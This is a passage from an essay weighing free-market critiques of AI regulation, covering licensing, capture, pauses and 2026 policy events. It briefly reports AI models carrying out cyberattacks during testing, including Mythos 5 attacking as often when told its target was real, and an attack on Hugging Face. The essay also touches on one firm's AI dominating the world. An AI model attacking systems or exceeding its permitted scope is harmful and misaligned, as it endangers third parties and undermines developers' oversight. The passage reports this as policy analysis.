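The essay uses Hayek to explain what would restrain developers without regulation. Users send billions of queries and corrections, and a company that offends or misleads them must respond or lose their business. This fairly describes how chatbots improve, but it works because mistakes are frequent and users notice them. A catastrophe would happen once and mostly harm people who aren't users. The essay would let the state act when someone demonstrably uses AI as a weapon or modifies it for crime, and would leave new kinds of harm to the courts. It does not address damage that a developer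 could never pay for.

One of its points does not depend on misreading the proposals. People blame officials when something goes wrong, but not for a medicine that was never invented, so officials will tend to be too cautious even if they are honest and the statute is modest.

### Howard on who would hold the licences

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, began *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) as a review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper written partly by people from OpenAI and Google. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards and suggested that the state might license the release of frontier models and perhaps their development. Howard describes this proposal accurately.

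His argument starts from the difference between having a model's files and using the model through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm, so a regulator who wants certainty must keep the files away from the public. The licensed companies would still have them, and if AI became extremely powerful, those companies would have an advantage over everyone else, including the government meant to regulate them. Criminals and rival states would try to steal the files, and ambitious people would try to take over the companies or the licensing board.

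Howard then considers two futures: one in which AI stops improving and licensing is an unnecessary nuisance, and another in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history and licensing gives it to a few firms just when that is most dangerous. In a third possible future, a model can help someone start an epidemic but cannot make its owner more powerful than a state. Restricting that model might save many lives without creating the tyranny he fears. He expects open access to let more people build defences, which is plausible for software, where a patch can spread in a day, but a vaccine takes much longer.

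He would accept more regulation than his attack on licensing might suggest. He supports rules for high-risk uses, liability for people who misuse AI, and disclosure about how developers build their models. He would even require safety checks before anyone connects AI to some sensitive infrastructure. A duty to disclose is therefore much closer to what he supports than to the licensing he attacked.

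However, he also claims that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, which counts against this claim. His advice not to hurry relied partly on an estimate that the chance of transformative AI by 2043 was below 1 percent. That estimate looks much less reliable after three more years of progress.

### Thierer on a world regulator

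In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer (2023) attacks real proposals for a global AI regulator, pauses in AI development, limits on computing power, and mass surveillance. He takes the surveillance proposal from Bostrom, whose "vulnerable world hypothesis" holds that some future invention might let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. Bostrom's possible responses included restricting dangerous information and materials, and monitoring people closely enough to stop an attack in progress. A liberal can understand these responses correctly and still oppose them.

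Thierer's main objection is the practical one that no major power will give up a capability its rivals may be developing in secret. He grants that the world's nuclear arsenals fell from more than 63,000 weapons in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000, but says nobody can tell how much treaties contributed, since the weapons are also very expensive to make. Computer code, he adds, has no comparable material cost. This is true of copying a model, but training a frontier model still takes large numbers of specialized chips, so a limit on training would be easier to enforce than he suggests.

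Thierer distinguishes between dangers better than most critics do. He accepts agreements against malicious uses, and thinks autonomous weapons and pervasive facial recognition by police may need some precautionary regulation. For most other AI, he prefers a general freedom to innovate, supported by voluntary standards. He has also warned elsewhere that policymakers may replace a hypothetical existential risk with a real one, authoritarian control over computation. That is a serious objection to a world authority that inspects everyone's computers, but a California law requiring a company to publish its safety plan does not give the state control over computation.

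### The critics of 2026

By 2026 free-market critics mostly wrote about particular proposals. In May the White House was considering a plan to vet frontier models before release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, said the plan would give the National Security Agency and another office first access to new models and effectively require government approval. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argued that if developers cannot predict their own models' failures, an official certificate will give people a false sense of security. Both described something close to a licence granted at officials' discretion, which also fails Hayek's criteria.

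Then in July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The pro-market newsletter Faster, Please! doubted that the government would manage it, citing political polarization and competition with China, and did not expect companies to act without the government. It conceded that the signatories seemed to recognize a collective action problem.

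David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, mocked Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, for wanting a "DMV for AI", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The DMV, which issues American driving licences, is known for its queues, but it must give a licence to anyone who passes the test. This is the only form of licensing that Hayek allowed. A liberal should worry more about an AI regulator that could refuse a licence to applicants who pass its test.

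Juan Londoño's *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (Cato Institute, 2026) answers a letter in which Sanders asked AI companies to pause. Londoño blames the incidents at Anthropic and Meta on testers who left their systems connected to the internet by mistake. He finds the attack on Hugging Face more worrying, but argues that companies should use it to build better test environments. He adds that a pause would take the best models away from people who defend computer systems, while attackers caught up. Sanders also cited new viruses created with AI's help as a danger, and Londoño replies that these viruses attack drug-resistant bacteria and could become treatments.

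He understands the proposal he rejects, and he says the potential for loss of control "should be taken seriously". But his explanation of the incidents is too reassuring, since the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 attacked just as often after being told that its target was real. He also does not explain what would make a careless company follow his advice about test environments. A rule requiring developers to isolate dangerous agents would make that advice law without requiring a pause.

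Kevin Frazier (2026) argues in *The AI Future*, a commentary that Cato republished, that legislators should attach expiry dates and mandatory reviews to their AI rules so that they can admit when a rule has not worked. He opposes both freezing AI and surrendering to it. A critic who takes this view objects to permanent and careless regulation, and could support a narrow safety law that met his conditions.

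### How a narrow rule grows

None of this answers a critic who accepts that a bill is narrow and general today but expects it to change. Public choice theory, which studies officials, voters and lobbyists as self-interested people, gives reasons to expect such changes. Suppose an amendment would protect five large developers from competition, and that this protection would be worth $200 million a year to each of them and cost 340 million Americans a total of $1 billion a year. Each developer would have a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while each American would lose about $3 a year and probably never hear of the amendment.

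In the United States, for example, a law against abuses by railways became a way to protect carriers from competitors. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to stop railways from charging unfair and discriminatory rates. In 1935 it extended the commission's authority to trucks, which were taking the railways' customers. A new trucking company then had to show that the public needed its service, and existing carriers could object. Congress did not undo most of the damage until 1980.

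The James Madison Institute makes the same prediction about AI, warning that "government chokepoints expand if left unchecked". Winter and Bullock, who want the state to build its capacity to regulate, agree that regulatory regimes are hard to change once they exist. They also point out that a law can quickly become useless. Congress regulated home taping in 1992, and personal computers soon made most of the law obsolete.

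The objection that companies can use regulation to block competitors is stronger against some rules than others. A licensing board already decides who may compete, so a lobbyist needs only to influence its decisions. A duty to publish test results doesn't let officials decide who may compete. A company that wanted protection from competitors might still get it, but it would first have to persuade the legislature, in public, to give officials that power.

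### Who gains from the rules

Critics also suspect that large developers want regulation because it will hurt smaller rivals. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. AEI's essay accepts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was sincere about the danger, but notes that the company's position surprised economists less than most people, because established firms can afford compliance costs that keep newcomers out. Mises Wire adds that the laboratories have advertised their models as dangerous since 2019, when OpenAI said it would withhold GPT-2, and that they often paired these warnings with requests for regulation. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to letting drug companies design the approval process for generic versions of their own products.

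The suspicion arises because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while a company with $50 million spends 40 percent. The new state laws mostly avoid this by applying their heavier duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A developer just above that threshold would still spend about 4 percent, forty times the share the $20 billion company spends.

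A company's motive for supporting a rule does not show whether the rule is good. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and the bootleggers because they wanted less competition. The bootleggers' support did not prove the Baptists wrong about drinking, but it was a good reason to read the law closely. The AI industry's record on regulation is also mixed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. They would hardly have opposed it if they had expected it to protect them.

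### Tabarrok and Kokotajlo

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) grants that private AI development has large externalities, but argues that regulation is justified only if someone can also show that governments can reliably improve companies' incentives. He argues that politicians have little reason to protect the victims of a global catastrophe, because most would live in other countries and many would suffer after the next election. He cites public debt and climate change as cases where governments have already passed large burdens to foreigners and future generations.

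Governments also want AI for weapons, policing and propaganda. Tabarrok cites the precedent of nuclear technology, where states held back civilian power while racing to build bombs. He expects AI regulation likewise to slow useful applications more than dangerous ones. Campaigners who win regulation may also come to regret it. The environmental movement won a law in 1970 requiring federal agencies to study the effects of their projects, and he says it now obstructs solar and wind farms while oil and gas have exemptions.

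Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, replied that advocates of regulation know all this, but think the world is in even more danger without regulation. He compared regulating AI to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise. The comparison supports regulation only if the danger without it is that great. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that someone who puts the risk at 10 percent may reasonably fear that a remedy designed for an 80 percent risk will bring totalitarianism, or put AI in the hands of governments that are worse than companies at controlling it.

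Another commenter asked how governments could be too short-sighted to trust if the alternative was companies that care about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that a retiring farmer will not exhaust his soil in his last season because that would lower the farm's price. This is a good argument about soil, but poisoning a neighbour's well with pesticide does not lower the farm's price unless the neighbour can make the owner pay.

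Kokotajlo's minimum proposal was to make developers report publicly what their internal systems can do and justify their claims about safety. Tabarrok's objections have little force against that, since it gives the state no model and no veto. Kokotajlo's maximum proposal was central planning, with a single United Nations project holding a monopoly on research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He also liked a complete pause, partly because a simple rule is harder for companies to capture than a complicated one. This is an awkward trade-off for liberals, because the rules that are hardest to corrupt may also forbid the most.

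In the same discussion, Matthew Barnett estimated the harm a pause could do. About 0.7 percent of people die each year, or 56 million out of eight billion. If AGI would prevent all those deaths, a one-year delay benefits people now alive only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo thought a well-timed one-year pause would lower it by at least 10 points. Barnett doubted that anyone had explained how. By August 2026 Kokotajlo had co-written a detailed plan for delaying superintelligence, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast.

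### Ball's case for writing the rule first

Dean Ball shares Tabarrok's fear of the state but draws the opposite conclusion. He writes in Hyperdimensional that he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", including rules on algorithmic discrimination and misinformation. But he is sure that the security agencies will not ignore a technology that others could use as a weapon. If nobody has defined their role before they step in, they may try to keep advanced AI for themselves. He therefore argues that people who distrust the state should write a narrow rule while they still have influence. He quotes the economist Tyler Cowen of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, who wants "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" that improve safety and give governments some control, "but not too much control".

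The events of June 2026 support Ball's prediction. On 2 June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme for sharing models with federal evaluators, after withdrawing a more ambitious draft. The order said that nothing in the section on the programme authorized compulsory licensing or preclearance. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to remove Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from public use, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Congress had passed no frontier AI law that could have invited this, and officials used a power it had given them for another purpose.

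Londoño wrote a month later, in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, that this approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves drugs. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that the White House denied approving or disapproving OpenAI's next release, but that companies knew they had to keep the government happy. The lack of a binding rule had created what Higgs calls regime uncertainty.

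The same events show a weakness in Ball's remedy. The June order already contained a written limit, but it did not protect Anthropic because it covered only one section of that order. A statute that lets a judge block dangerous models would give the state one more power and protect developers no better if the Commerce Department could still use export controls instead. To contain the state, the statute must also say that officials may restrict a model only through the procedure it sets out. The Center for American Progress proposes part of this, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to overrule a restriction.

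Even a procedure that the law declares exclusive may not survive an emergency. In 1978 Congress required a special court's approval for wiretaps on foreign spies inside the United States, and declared that procedure exclusive. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorized wiretaps without the court's approval. When the press revealed this in 2005, critics could at least point to the law he had bypassed, but in 2008 Congress changed the law to permit much of what he had done.

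Higgs is better known for his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, which argues that governments grow in emergencies and never shrink all the way back. On that theory, a law written calmly before an attack is likely to be narrower than one written afterward, but the first law will not necessarily prevent the second. A libertarian could instead ask Congress to limit export controls without adding any safety rule, which would avoid creating a new power. Ball would probably answer that Congress is unlikely to take powers away from the security agencies without offering the public some other protection, and the incidents of 2026 make that answer persuasive.

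His plan to put private bodies between the state and the laboratories also has critics. He and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, proposed compulsory audits. *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile article in the newsletter The Dossier, calls these audits a "textbook regulatory moat". The charge is fair if every developer must pay for the same audit, but much weaker if small developers are exempt.

### When the companies remake the world

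Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* turns the charge of central planning back on the critics. Ball had written that the conservative in him distrusts "top-down projects to remake the world", including libertarian ones, and the article replies that unregulated AI may be one. Some of the industry's leaders expect AI to create a permanent underclass, and many have absorbed Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. If one company's AI got far enough ahead to dominate the world, leaving companies alone would have produced the world government that classical liberals fear.

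The argument combines two different outcomes. A company that gains power because people freely buy its product is not a planner in Hayek's sense, since nobody has to obey it, and the harm principle gives liberals no grounds for stopping it. But a company that could overpower states could coerce everyone, so liberals have as much reason to prevent that as to prevent a government monopoly. Howard's warning about a few firms with unrivalled models applies whether the firms got there through licences or competition. The danger depends, however, on one developer gaining a decisive lead, and in 2026 several developers were still close to each other.

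Ball told Compact that he does not think a singleton is likely. He cited the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, since it remade the world in ways nobody could have predicted. He said that much of it was done to people rather than by them, and that a reasonable person at the time might have opposed it, but that it ended well. The precedent gives less support to leaving industry alone than it first appears to, because Parliament regulated industry during that period. In 1863, while Mill was still alive, it ordered Britain's alkali works to condense at least 95 percent of the acid gas that was ruining their neighbours' crops, and left the owners to work out how.
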